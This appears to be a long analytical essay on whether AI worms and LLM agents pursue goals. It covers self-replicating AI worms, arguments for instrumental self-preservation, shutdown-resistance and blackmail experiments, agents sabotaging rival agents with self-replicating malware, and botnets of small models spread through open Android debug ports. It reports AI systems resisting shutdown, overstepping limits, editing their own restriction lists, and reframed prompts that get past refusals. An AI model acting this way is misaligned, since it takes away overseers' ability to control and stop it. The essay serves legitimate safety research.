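Together, the text, model and harness come close to having a represented objective. To be sure they have one, we would want evidence that changing the text changes what the worm does. Guan and colleagues' worm behaves differently at each stage as its goal changes, but the harness changes the worm's tools at the same time, so the text may not be the whole cause.

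The worm's objective is to spread, and survival is only indirectly part of it. The team thinks the worm inferred that an automatic restart would help with the general aim of keeping a copy running. If so, survival was briefly an instrumental goal. Two runs are limited evidence, but nobody wrote this restart rule, whereas programmers wrote every survival rule in the Morris worm, Conficker and Mirai.

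The worm does change its approach when one fails, but often because a fixed rule forces it to. During development, Guan and colleagues found that the model kept returning to approaches that had already failed, so they added a rule to the harness that makes it drop an approach after several failures in a row. The model then comes up with something else to try.

The unplanned incidents are better evidence of flexibility, because no rule covered them. In one fairly clear example of Bennett's "somehow", a download failed because of a problem with a security certificate, and the worm identified the cause and switched to a type of connection that didn't need a certificate.

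The researchers wrote the aim, but training also influenced the model's behaviour, most clearly in its refusals. At the third stage of Palisade's test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 runs. The team attributes the high rate to the target's name, which appeared in the prompt. No earlier worm could refuse its instructions, but in these runs whatever training had taught the model about unauthorised access outweighed the written aim.

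The studies show little about how spreading trades off against other aims, because the worms had few other aims. When the worm edited its list of forbidden machines, it put spreading ahead of a restriction in its own files. But it isn't clear whether the model treated the list as a rule it should obey or as a technical obstacle. A more informative test would be whether the worm stops when the person who released it orders it to.

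### Instructions and roles

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the model has a goal. They could argue that it produced the commands needed to spread because it was told to spread, just as it would have written a poem if asked.

*Role-play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes this doubt more precise by describing what a chatbot does as role-play. We can then use words such as "wants" and "believes" for the character without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. The preprint version applies this idea to self-preservation. A model prompted with human-like dialogue may well play a human character, and human characters usually have an instinct for survival. On this account, the system is playing an entity with an agenda, or more strictly many possible entities at once, and has no agenda of its own.

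The account fits these worms unusually well because both teams explicitly gave the model a role. In its standard prompt, Palisade tells the model that it is an autonomous penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses. Guan and colleagues use a harness that changes the model's persona from stage to stage. Palisade also found that presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation could overcome refusals, as one might expect if the model's behavior depends on the role it is given.

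Apparent survival behaviour can depend on such framing too. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents in a simulated world were running out of energy, and one could attack the other to take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials with the default prompt, but in 17 percent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Five other models never attacked under either prompt.

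This is weaker support for the role-play account than it looks. The published averages fit six trials for each prompt, which would mean five attacks under one prompt and one under the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. The interpretation is also uncertain, because a change of framing can change what an agent has reason to believe is at stake, and so change its behaviour even if its goals stay the same. Somebody who badly wants to stay alive will still behave differently in a board game, where losing doesn't kill anyone.

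Behaviour can be harmful even when it is role-play. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do "at least as much harm as a real human facing a severe threat" (quoted in a blog post by Glessmer, 2025).

An aim can guide what someone does even if it came from someone else. People hired to move a sofa have no interest of their own in where it ends up, but they take the stairs if the lift is broken and unscrew the sofa's legs if it won't go through the door. Predicting what they will do next requires knowing where the sofa is going, and it hardly matters that the customer chose the place. Similarly, the best way to predict that the worm might remove a faulty check from its copy's code was to know that it was trying to get a copy running.

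The role-play account doesn't really conflict with this. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* reads it as mainly a heuristic for understanding behaviour without making strong claims about what underlies it. Shanahan himself says on his university page, *Large Language Models*, that further development could gradually make it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to these systems more literally.

The source of a worm's aim matters if its instructions change. If the aim comes entirely from written instructions, replacing them should give the worm a different aim, and a defender who could edit the right file might be able to stop it. If the model had instead acquired an aim of spreading during training, it might ignore the edit or undo it. Nothing in either study suggests that these models had such an aim.

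### Looking for an objective inside a model

Editing the instruction would show whether a worm depends on it, but not how the model uses the instruction. The model might have learned only that certain commands tend to follow certain words. Or it might form an internal state that represents a copy of the worm running elsewhere, and choose commands according to whether they would produce such a copy. Both could produce the same behaviour in familiar conditions, so researchers also have to look inside the model.

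Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this for a much simpler task. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model had to reach the goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

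The researchers first tested the model's behaviour. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Habits from training might likewise lead a worm's model to deviate from its written instruction.

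Next they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the activations. The activations contained an approximate map of the grid. The probe was right about 70 percent of the time, and on average it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position, even on the largest grids.

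But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model used the blurred map, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on it and compared them with the model's. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Also, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the blurred map, as if the model were heading for a goal whose location it had slightly wrong. Chance must account for some of this, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are good. The result is still some evidence that the model uses the map, because we would have little reason to expect its mistakes to fit a particular wrong map if it were only matching words to moves.

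Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves from its activations. After the model had reasoned in writing, the probe got the next move right 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It was much less accurate further ahead, getting five moves in a row right at most 7 percent of the time, with activations recorded before the reasoning. Guessing would get five in a row right 0.1 percent of the time, but that is easy to beat because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares.

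The most important test is whether changing the model's internal state changes its behaviour to match. The researchers replaced activations in the original run with activations from runs in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. Replacing a single layer's activations had no effect at the positions where the probe had found the map.

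Replacing everything the model computes as it reads the grid is nearly the same as showing it a different grid, so doing so doesn't identify a state that represents the goal. Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and say the causal link is not yet established. Their results are decent evidence that the model has an internal state representing the goal's location, but they don't settle whether the model uses that state, which it must do to have a represented objective.

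### From grids to networks

These findings come from one small model that could see the whole board. Arghal and colleagues also tried grids with hidden squares, but abandoned them because the models did so badly. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, returned to areas it had already explored and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. A worm on an unfamiliar network constantly faces this sort of problem.

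Guan and colleagues' model had a similar weakness. It kept repeating failed attacks, so they had the harness keep a written record of what had failed. The harness also affects where we should look for the worm's objective. Each step involves several separate calls to the model, each starting from a newly assembled prompt, and activations don't carry over between calls. A probe might show that the model represents the outcome during a call, but the aim lasts all week because the harness keeps writing it into the prompt. The sentence in the prompt is therefore part of what gives the worm an objective, and finding a state inside the model would show how the model uses that sentence.

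A probe for this goal would also be harder to train. A researcher can mark a goal on a grid and check whether the probe finds it, but "a working copy on another machine" has no coordinates. Researchers could instead record the model's activations while the worm tries to copy itself, and again while the same harness, with the same tools, makes a harmless inventory of the network. A probe trained to tell the two apart might only be detecting words in the instructions. That explanation would be much less likely if the probe still worked after the researchers reworded the instructions or translated them into another language.

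The worm's mistakes would also be useful evidence, as they were on the grid. Suppose it misclassifies a crashed copy as running. If its activations then resemble those after a real success, and it moves on to the next machine, its behaviour is following its internal representation of the situation.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by altering the model's activations to match those after a successful copy, while every message the model reads still reports a failure. If the model then stopped trying to start the copy, whichever method it had been about to use, and could still do other tasks normally, the altered state would be a good candidate for part of a represented objective. If the model carried on as before, the probe would probably have found something the model doesn't use.

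Outside researchers could run these tests on Qwen but not on Claude or GPT, whose activations they can't access. A defender who seized an infected machine with a GPU might get both the model's weights and the harness's notes. Unless the attacker had encrypted the notes, they would be far easier to read than the weights.

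## Agents that spread or resist removal while doing another task

The Toronto and Palisade teams' worms spread because they were instructed to. An agent with a different task might also copy itself or resist removal if it worked out that doing so would help it complete that task. Persistence would then be a goal that nobody had given it. There is a well-known argument that we should expect this, and several recent experiments seem at first sight to confirm it.

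### Why almost any aim might lead to self-protection

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) predicted that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself. Nobody has to give the robot a fear of death for this to happen. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The agent has an aim that its own future actions could advance, such as winning games of chess.
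2. It can foresee that if someone turns it off, it will win no more games.
3. It chooses whichever action it expects to serve the aim best.
4. So if it can cheaply prevent the shutdown, it will, unless something else it cares about counts against doing so.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends.

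The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012 that achieving certain "instrumental values" would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Thorstad (2026) quotes this claim in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Self-preservation is the usual example. On this view, an agent could resist being switched off without valuing its own existence.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) makes a similar case for copying. He argues that an agent can protect its aim by keeping copies of itself in different places, because losing any one copy then matters less. He expects each copy to still protect itself, since it can be more certain of its own commitment to the aim than of the other copies'.

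We can work out how strong the incentive is. Suppose the agent expects its aim to reach a value *V* if it keeps running and *W* if someone stops it. The chance of a shutdown is *g* if the agent does nothing and *f* if it interferes, and interfering costs *c* in terms of other things it cares about. Interfering is worthwhile when

$$(g - f)(V - W) > c$$

If the robot would win 1,000 more games by staying on and none if shut down, cutting the chance of shutdown from 50 to 10 percent is worth 400 games on average. If its owner has a second robot that would win 990 games in its place, the same cut is worth only four. If the second robot would win more games than the first, the first has a reason to turn itself off.

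In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a result of this kind, which Thorstad sets out. Under six assumptions, an agent reliably prevents its shutdown when it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably causes its shutdown when it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results and not about whether it has interfered, which amounts to setting *c* at zero.

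Thorstad's main objection is that real agents may have many aims, including doing what people ask, and that staying on can serve one aim while damaging another. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. So we can't predict resistance from a single aim without knowing what else the agent cares about and how much. This is a good objection to the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown, but a much weaker one to the claim that such agents have a reason to resist, which something else has to outweigh. Omohundro allows for competing aims, since he defines his "drives" as tendencies that an agent acts on "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

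In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. The biases he finds include one towards preserving those desires and one towards choices that leave less to chance, but neither is quite a bias towards staying switched on.

### What the agent must be able to do

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (transcript, 2009), Omohundro describes an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he assumes that it can model the results of its actions to some extent. A scripted worm neither chooses its actions this way nor models their results. The table compares Conficker with a language-model agent working on an ordinary task.

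| What the argument requires | Conficker | A language-model agent with a task |
|---|---|---|
| An aim that is unfinished when someone stops it | None that it represents | Usually, until the task is done |
| A prediction that stopping would defeat the aim | None | Possible, if it learns of the threat |
| A choice of actions based on that prediction | None, since its responses are fixed | Possible |
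| Some means of preventing the shutdown | Those its programmers supplied | Depends on its access and skill |
| No stronger aim on the other side | Nothing to weigh | Depends on its instructions and training |

Conficker's programmers went through the reasoning themselves and gave the worm only the conclusion, such as the code that blocked security updates.

### What the Fudan prompts asked for

The language-model agent in the table could meet all five requirements, but a test can show this only if the researchers haven't given it the aim of persisting. This is a problem for a much-cited study from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers tested 32 systems ten times each, combining a different model with the same harness in each system. Eleven of the systems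 started a working copy of themselves, including the model, on another virtual machine at least once. The best succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. One with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30 percent.

The prompt began "Replicate yourself as a new running instance" and supplied the credentials for obtaining the new machine. The systems had to work out the procedure, which is an achievement, but the researchers set the aim.

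Pan and colleagues then tested one of the successful systems, based on Qwen2.5-72B, in further situations. In the most interesting one, an upgrade, the system read a file saying that its current version would be shut down permanently because it might replicate, and that a new version would take over. The system copied itself to another server. The paper describes this as replication "without explicit instructions", and nobody had told the system to make a copy. But it had been instructed to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and the file had mentioned replication. An engineer given the same instruction might have understood it as a request to keep the service running, whichever version provided it.

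This case supports only part of Omohundro's argument. The system seems to have chosen to copy itself as a way to persist, but the goal of persisting came from the prompt.

In another situation, the prompt told the system to find its own program and "prevent your process from being killed". The system set up a background program that restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Once that program was running, restarting the system took no more planning than it does in a simple worm, where a pair of processes restart each other.

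Pan and colleagues ran this prompt only once, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. A system that succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts could still have succeeded on that one.

The system's behaviour when resources were short is in some ways more revealing. When it was again told to replicate, but onto a machine with too little disk space or with the necessary network ports in use, it deleted existing files and shut down other services. The prompt had not asked for either action, so the system found these means itself, although they served an assigned aim.

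### Three copies of Claude on one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions mentioned neither copying nor survival. The researchers told three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite the server-side code of one application on a fourth machine in a new programming language. Each copy had a different target language, and at first none had information about the others. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

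A copy would make progress, then find that something had undone its work. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic describes the code they used as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. It says these conflicts occurred consistently, but not how many episodes included self-replicating malware.

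It does give figures for how the conflicts ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed on a way to stop. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or never ended. In other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up. But the stronger Mythos models often locked the others out first, and in some episodes they later restored access and agreed to a truce.

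In their written reasoning, some agents weighed conflicting aims. Mythos Preview considered cutting off the other agents' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against endless competing redeployments that would leave the application unusable. After one truce, Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had disguised.

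Anthropic's explanation is that agents can follow an instruction too literally and lose sight of what the person who gave it would want. It thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. It also sees a tension between giving agents enough independence to finish long tasks and expecting them to stop and ask a human when their instructions are unclear.

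This case comes much closer than the Fudan study to showing an aim that nobody wrote down. The orders concerned programming languages, and the agents added the aim of keeping their own work in place and their rivals out. But "survival" is a slightly misleading word for that aim, because an agent that lost its account on the fourth machine kept running on its own machine. The agents were defending their version of the application and their ability to work on it. None of the examples in Anthropic's account involves a model copying itself.

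In many of the truces, when this aim conflicted with others, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. An agent that wanted its code to persist as an end in itself would have had a reason to leave some behind. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two handed over the application, abandoning the tasks their users had set.

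### Means, imitation or artefact

There are at least three possible explanations for behaviour like this. The agent may protect itself or its work as a means to the task. It may be imitating characters in its training data who don't want to die, as the role-play account suggests. Or the behaviour may mostly reflect how researchers set up the test. These explanations can overlap, and different experiments support different ones.

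The best evidence that agents resist shutdown in order to finish a task comes from an experiment by Palisade Research. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

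Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, then investigated why in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they stated clearly that obeying the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. The resistance also stopped when they asked the models to shut down only after finishing the task. The formula above predicts this, because staying on gains nothing once the task is done. Thorstad adds that the models still complied after learning that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. We would expect an agent that valued its own existence to find that alarming.

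Clear instructions worked better on some models than on others. In Palisade's runs, asking the models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the request overrode everything else cut its resistance to 2 percent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda note that obedience doesn't prove a model has no wish to survive, since the wish might be weaker than its tendency to follow instructions.

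Readers of their post disagreed about whether the distinction matters. One argued that a model needs no lasting drive to survive, because it could work out in each new session that staying on is useful for its task. Another replied that if the goal comes from the prompt, the limits on it can too. Both seem right, and the practical question is how reliably models obey those limits.

The behavior in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* is harder to explain as a way to complete a task. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulated company to prevent its own shutdown. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most of the models still used blackmail in a variation where the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement system had the same priorities. If the replacement would do the same work at least as well, a model had little or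 nothing to gain for the company by staying.

Some of the models' reasons still fit Omohundro's argument. One reason was that nobody could verify the replacement's priorities, which closely resembles his point that an agent is surer of itself than of its copies. Other reasons were bare assertions, such as "Self-preservation is critical", or invented rules that permitted it. These look more like imitation, since people in stories and in life say such things without working out what their survival is for. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

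Imitation may also explain why some models protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which the prompts didn't stress the importance of finishing a task. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had a history of friendly dealings. This had no obvious benefit for Gemini's own survival, but loyalty to a colleague is common in human writing. However, a test that establishes a friendship and then threatens the friend comes close to telling the model that it is in a story about loyalty.

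The resistance to shutdown in the maths experiment may be an artefact of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle, and its output sometimes raised the possibility that getting past the warning was the real test. A reply under the post compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume that the voice was part of the game. The Fudan results are more clearly artefacts, because the prompts asked for persistence.

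Anthropic's turf war is harder to dismiss in this way. The researchers did create the conflict and give the agents enough access to fight, but they based the test on something they had seen in real use, and two departments could plausibly give agents incompatible orders for the same server. The task reading explains the most here, because the agents began to protect their work when others undid it, and many stopped once they understood that the others had conflicting orders. The agents probably copied many of their methods, since programs that kill their rivals have been common at least since Mirai, but their task still gave them a reason to use those methods.

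But the losers of the language contest stopped fighting, so the task can't have been the agents' only aim. This is Thorstad's point about agents with several aims.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

Researchers could vary one feature of a test at a time and see whether the resistance changes. The table lists the results we would expect under each reading.

| Change to the test | Means to the task | Imitation | Artefact |
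|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent will finish the task, and the model can check this | Resistance falls sharply | Little change if the story stays the same | Little change if it still looks like a puzzle |
| The warning has the same content in dull administrative language | Little change | Resistance falls | Resistance may fall, as the warning is less dramatic |
| The conflict arises in ordinary work, with nothing staged | Little change | Little change | Resistance mostly disappears |
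| The agent can complete the task only by shutting itself down | It shuts itself down | It hesitates if the wording suggests a threat to its life | Depends on what it takes the test to be |

The most informative case would be an agent that stays on even when shutting down would serve its task. Suppose an agent has to process a large file on a machine with too little memory, and a simple script could finish the job if the agent shut itself down to free the space. Thornley's theorem predicts that an agent concerned only with the file will do so. If the agent understood that shutting down would let the script finish the job and still refused, or kept looking for worse solutions that let it stay on, it would be giving survival some weight beyond its usefulness for the task.

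Anthropic's test would also be worth repeating with agents that know each other's orders from the start, because some of the sabotage may have come from mistaking colleagues for attackers. If the agents still fought, the incompatible orders would be enough to explain the sabotage. If they agreed to a truce right away, the misunderstanding would be a large part of the cause.

None of these changes would show whether a model can acquire an aim that outlasts its instructions. One commenter on the DeepMind post suggested giving a model an aim through further training, then asking it to accept a shutdown that conflicts with that aim. If a plain statement of priorities stopped the resistance in models with a prompted aim but not in those with a trained one, that would be evidence that a new prompt can't easily replace the trained aim. Such experiments would need far more runs than most described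 here. A model that resists in one run out of 40 on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no resistance in 120 runs.

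## Botnets of small AI models

The agents that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's test used models that the company controls, so it could have stopped them all by refusing their requests. A model running on hijacked household devices would be harder to stop. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) says that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. Anthropic published the post on 12 October 2026, and security specialists were arguing about it by the next day.

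The malware they describe would carry a model's weights. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026), a Czech report on the post, lists five steps: the model finds a target, gains the ability to run code there, sends over the weights and supporting software, and starts the model on the new device, which then repeats the process. Getting the model to run (called "inference") on an unfamiliar device is the step that most clearly separates this malware from older worms.

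### The experiments

Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the nine included Apple computers, servers, a small Nvidia board and a Google AI chip. Mirai's operators had to prepare code for each new kind of chip, so a model that could do this itself would save an attacker a lot of work.

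In another experiment, the researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion weights, on 15 off-brand TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model was too big for any one box's memory, so they split it across all 15, which exchanged intermediate results over a local network. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly 18 words a minute, which is slower than most people type.

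At that speed, making a copy takes days. The researchers estimate that on boxes like these, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new device, and Gemma would need 71 to 150. Tom's Hardware points out that a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

Only one experiment covered the whole cycle. It used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Each had an open port for Android Debug Bridge, which lets developers control a device remotely. The port required no login, so an agent could connect without breaking in. An agent using GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, spread to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle without GLM-5.2 directing it.

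But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninetieth as many weights, on each device. Shutting down the server would presumably have ended the spread and left the Llama models idle, but the predicted botnet would have no such off switch.

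Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success because of the open port, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). But Centrum.cz reports that some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with the port open, and that a real botnet called Kimwolf exploited such boxes. Standard Android keeps the port closed until someone opens it in the developer settings. The trial is therefore some evidence about the worst-made devices, but very little about the rest.

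### How fast and how far

Zhou and Freeman expect a model small enough to run on cheap devices to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate. They base it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and assume that small models will keep improving at their historical rate.

A general score may be a poor guide here. Small models can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them, and a model could match GLM-5.2 on the index while still being worse at combining steps. A better model would also still be limited by the speed of the TV box it runs on. Still, Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry about this around the summer of 2027, only about half a year later.

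A botnet of small models could grow large even if each copy spreads slowly. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, enough for about 133,000 copies of Gemma at 15 devices per copy. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which would take between seven and fifteen weeks if every copy set up another every 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware gives a much longer time of around 6,300 years to infect two million devices because it adds together the time of all the copies, a great many of which would be working at once by the end.

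The estimate of seven to fifteen weeks holds only if every attempt succeeds and nobody cleans or unplugs an infected box. A copy spread over 15 boxes is particularly easy to interrupt. If each box restarts once a month, one of the 15 will restart every two days on average, while setting up the next copy takes three to six days. The malware would therefore need spare boxes or some way to recover its work.

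The reward for the attacker would also be small. Anthropic estimates that all 133,000 copies together would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware suggests a more practical design in which ordinary code does the routine work and consults a model only when something unexpected happens, so most of the infected devices would not need a model.

### The dispute

A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a much bigger claim. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes his warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article on the warning, he meant more powerful agents whose behaviour still departs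 from human aims.

Amodei gave few details of how this would happen. Sabin thinks he was extrapolating from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a hacking test with their safety filters off. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told her that the internet has too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover to be likely. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, was more worried. He said agents could do billions of dollars of damage without taking over everything, by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

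Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that a traditional botnet runs on hijacked devices for almost nothing, while AI agents need a model and the computing power to run it. He called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because a company that provides the model can cut the agents off, and attackers who run their own model have to pay for the hardware.

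Zhou and Freeman's work partly answers Lee, since hijacked TV boxes would provide free computing power. But it does little to defend Amodei, because the equivalent of 40 GPUs, scattered over two million devices, would not support a large swarm of powerful agents. Such a swarm would probably have to hijack data centres, and The Korea Times notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial ones. The October results make a small, slow botnet more plausible but add very little support for a takeover of the internet by September 2027.

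Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was unimpressed even by the smaller claim. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), he calls the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", and says that running a small model on cheap televisions doesn't amount to a security crisis. Anthropic had a commercial reason to attract attention, as it filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thinks the company is more likely worried about reckless competitors. We can't judge from either motive whether the forecast is right, and the post does disclose the open port and the separate server.

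Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech worm researcher, expects self-replicating models to appear eventually but told Engadget that Anthropic had not shown one. He calls the description "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the researchers split a model across devices, so no device receives a complete copy. He expects a real AI botnet to install on most machines a small coordinating program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

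Bailey is right about the GLM-5.2 trial, which installed a different model. Splitting a model across machines seems less of an obstacle. If 15 machines jointly running Gemma set up Gemma on another 15, the group would have copied itself even though no single machine had. The experiments didn't show that either.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that there had been no self-replication, no hacking and "no agency". The open port supports his claim about hacking. Whether there was agency depends on what he meant by the word. The researchers supplied the aim, but Qwen3.5-9B had to work out how to get a model running on several very different machines. A fixed script written for one machine could not have done that.

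Zhou and Freeman are unsure what form replication will take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them suggesting a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centres, or one that scams people to pay for its computing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the possibility is worth considering after several months of revelations about rogue AI agents, but says nobody yet knows how likely it is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Her position seems the most defensible, because the trials measured what models can do on prepared machines, not how often anything similar would succeed elsewhere.

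Commenting on Palisade's study in May 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said he knew of nobody who had released malware that copied itself with a local language model. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also reports his view that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would be very easy to notice. Smaller models reduce that problem but don't remove it. In October, Anthropic still said that fully autonomous self-replicating AI did not exist, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа.

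### What later copies inherit

Some worms change their code and behaviour as they spread. Bailey says an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to do the same, which Anthropic did not attempt. The researchers did let copies of Qwen3.5-9B pass notes to their successors. 24 часа describes these notes as records of what earlier copies had done. Centrum.cz reports that the success rate for setting up inference rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent.

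This suggests that Bailey's condition is too strict, since the notes improved what later copies did without retraining. The notes also let a copy pass on what it learned by trying, whereas a program in Tierra could pass on a useful change only after a random error had produced it.

The improvement could determine whether a botnet grows or shrinks. Suppose each attempt to make a copy takes 28 hours, whether or not it works. With a success rate of 45 percent, a copy has to last about 62 hours on average to replace itself. At 84 percent, it has to last only about 33 hours. In practice, copies would have to last longer, because the researchers measured the success rate for only one of the five steps, and the other four can also fail.

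Notes about hardware change a copy's methods. Its aim may also change, depending on what happens to each thing it inherits.

| Inherited part | How it can change | Likely effect on the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An exact copy doesn't change, but a parent may install a different model, as GLM-5.2 did | The same weights keep whatever training put there, including a tendency to refuse, while a different model may follow the same instructions differently |
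| Instructions | A copy may edit or reword them | Direct, because they state the aim |
| Notes | Each copy can add to them | Usually none, unless a note adds a rule or gives a reason to ignore one |

Computers can copy files without errors, so if the weights and instructions stay the same and the notes contain only technical tips, the hundredth copy will probably have the same aim as the first. But an agent that can write files can also change them, as the Toronto worm did when it deleted entries from its list of forbidden machines. A later copy would inherit the shorter list and might be unable to detect the deletions.

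An original instruction could also lose influence as notes accumulate around it, even if nobody edits it. In the Morris II tests, Gemini Pro became less likely to obey the worm's text as more emails surrounded it. A harness could prevent the original instruction from losing influence by repeating it prominently at every step.

Some instructions are much more likely than others to survive repeated copying. Suppose malware has two instructions, to copy itself and to stop when its operator says so, and each new copy has a 1 percent chance of losing each one. A copy that loses the instruction to copy itself leaves no descendants, while a copy that loses only the instruction to stop keeps spreading. After 100 generations, which would take roughly ten months at 71 hours each, every copy still spreading has the instruction to copy itself, but only about 37 percent still have the instruction to stop.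 This can happen even if no copy has a goal of escaping its operator.

Existing experiments offer only indirect evidence about such changes. Cohen and colleagues tested whether a text still worked after being passed on, as did Zha and Wang. In Palisade's chain, every copy received the same prompt, so the wording could not drift. Anthropic's test with notes measured success at a technical task. We can't tell from these results whether a late copy would make the same choice as an early one when spreading conflicted with another instruction.

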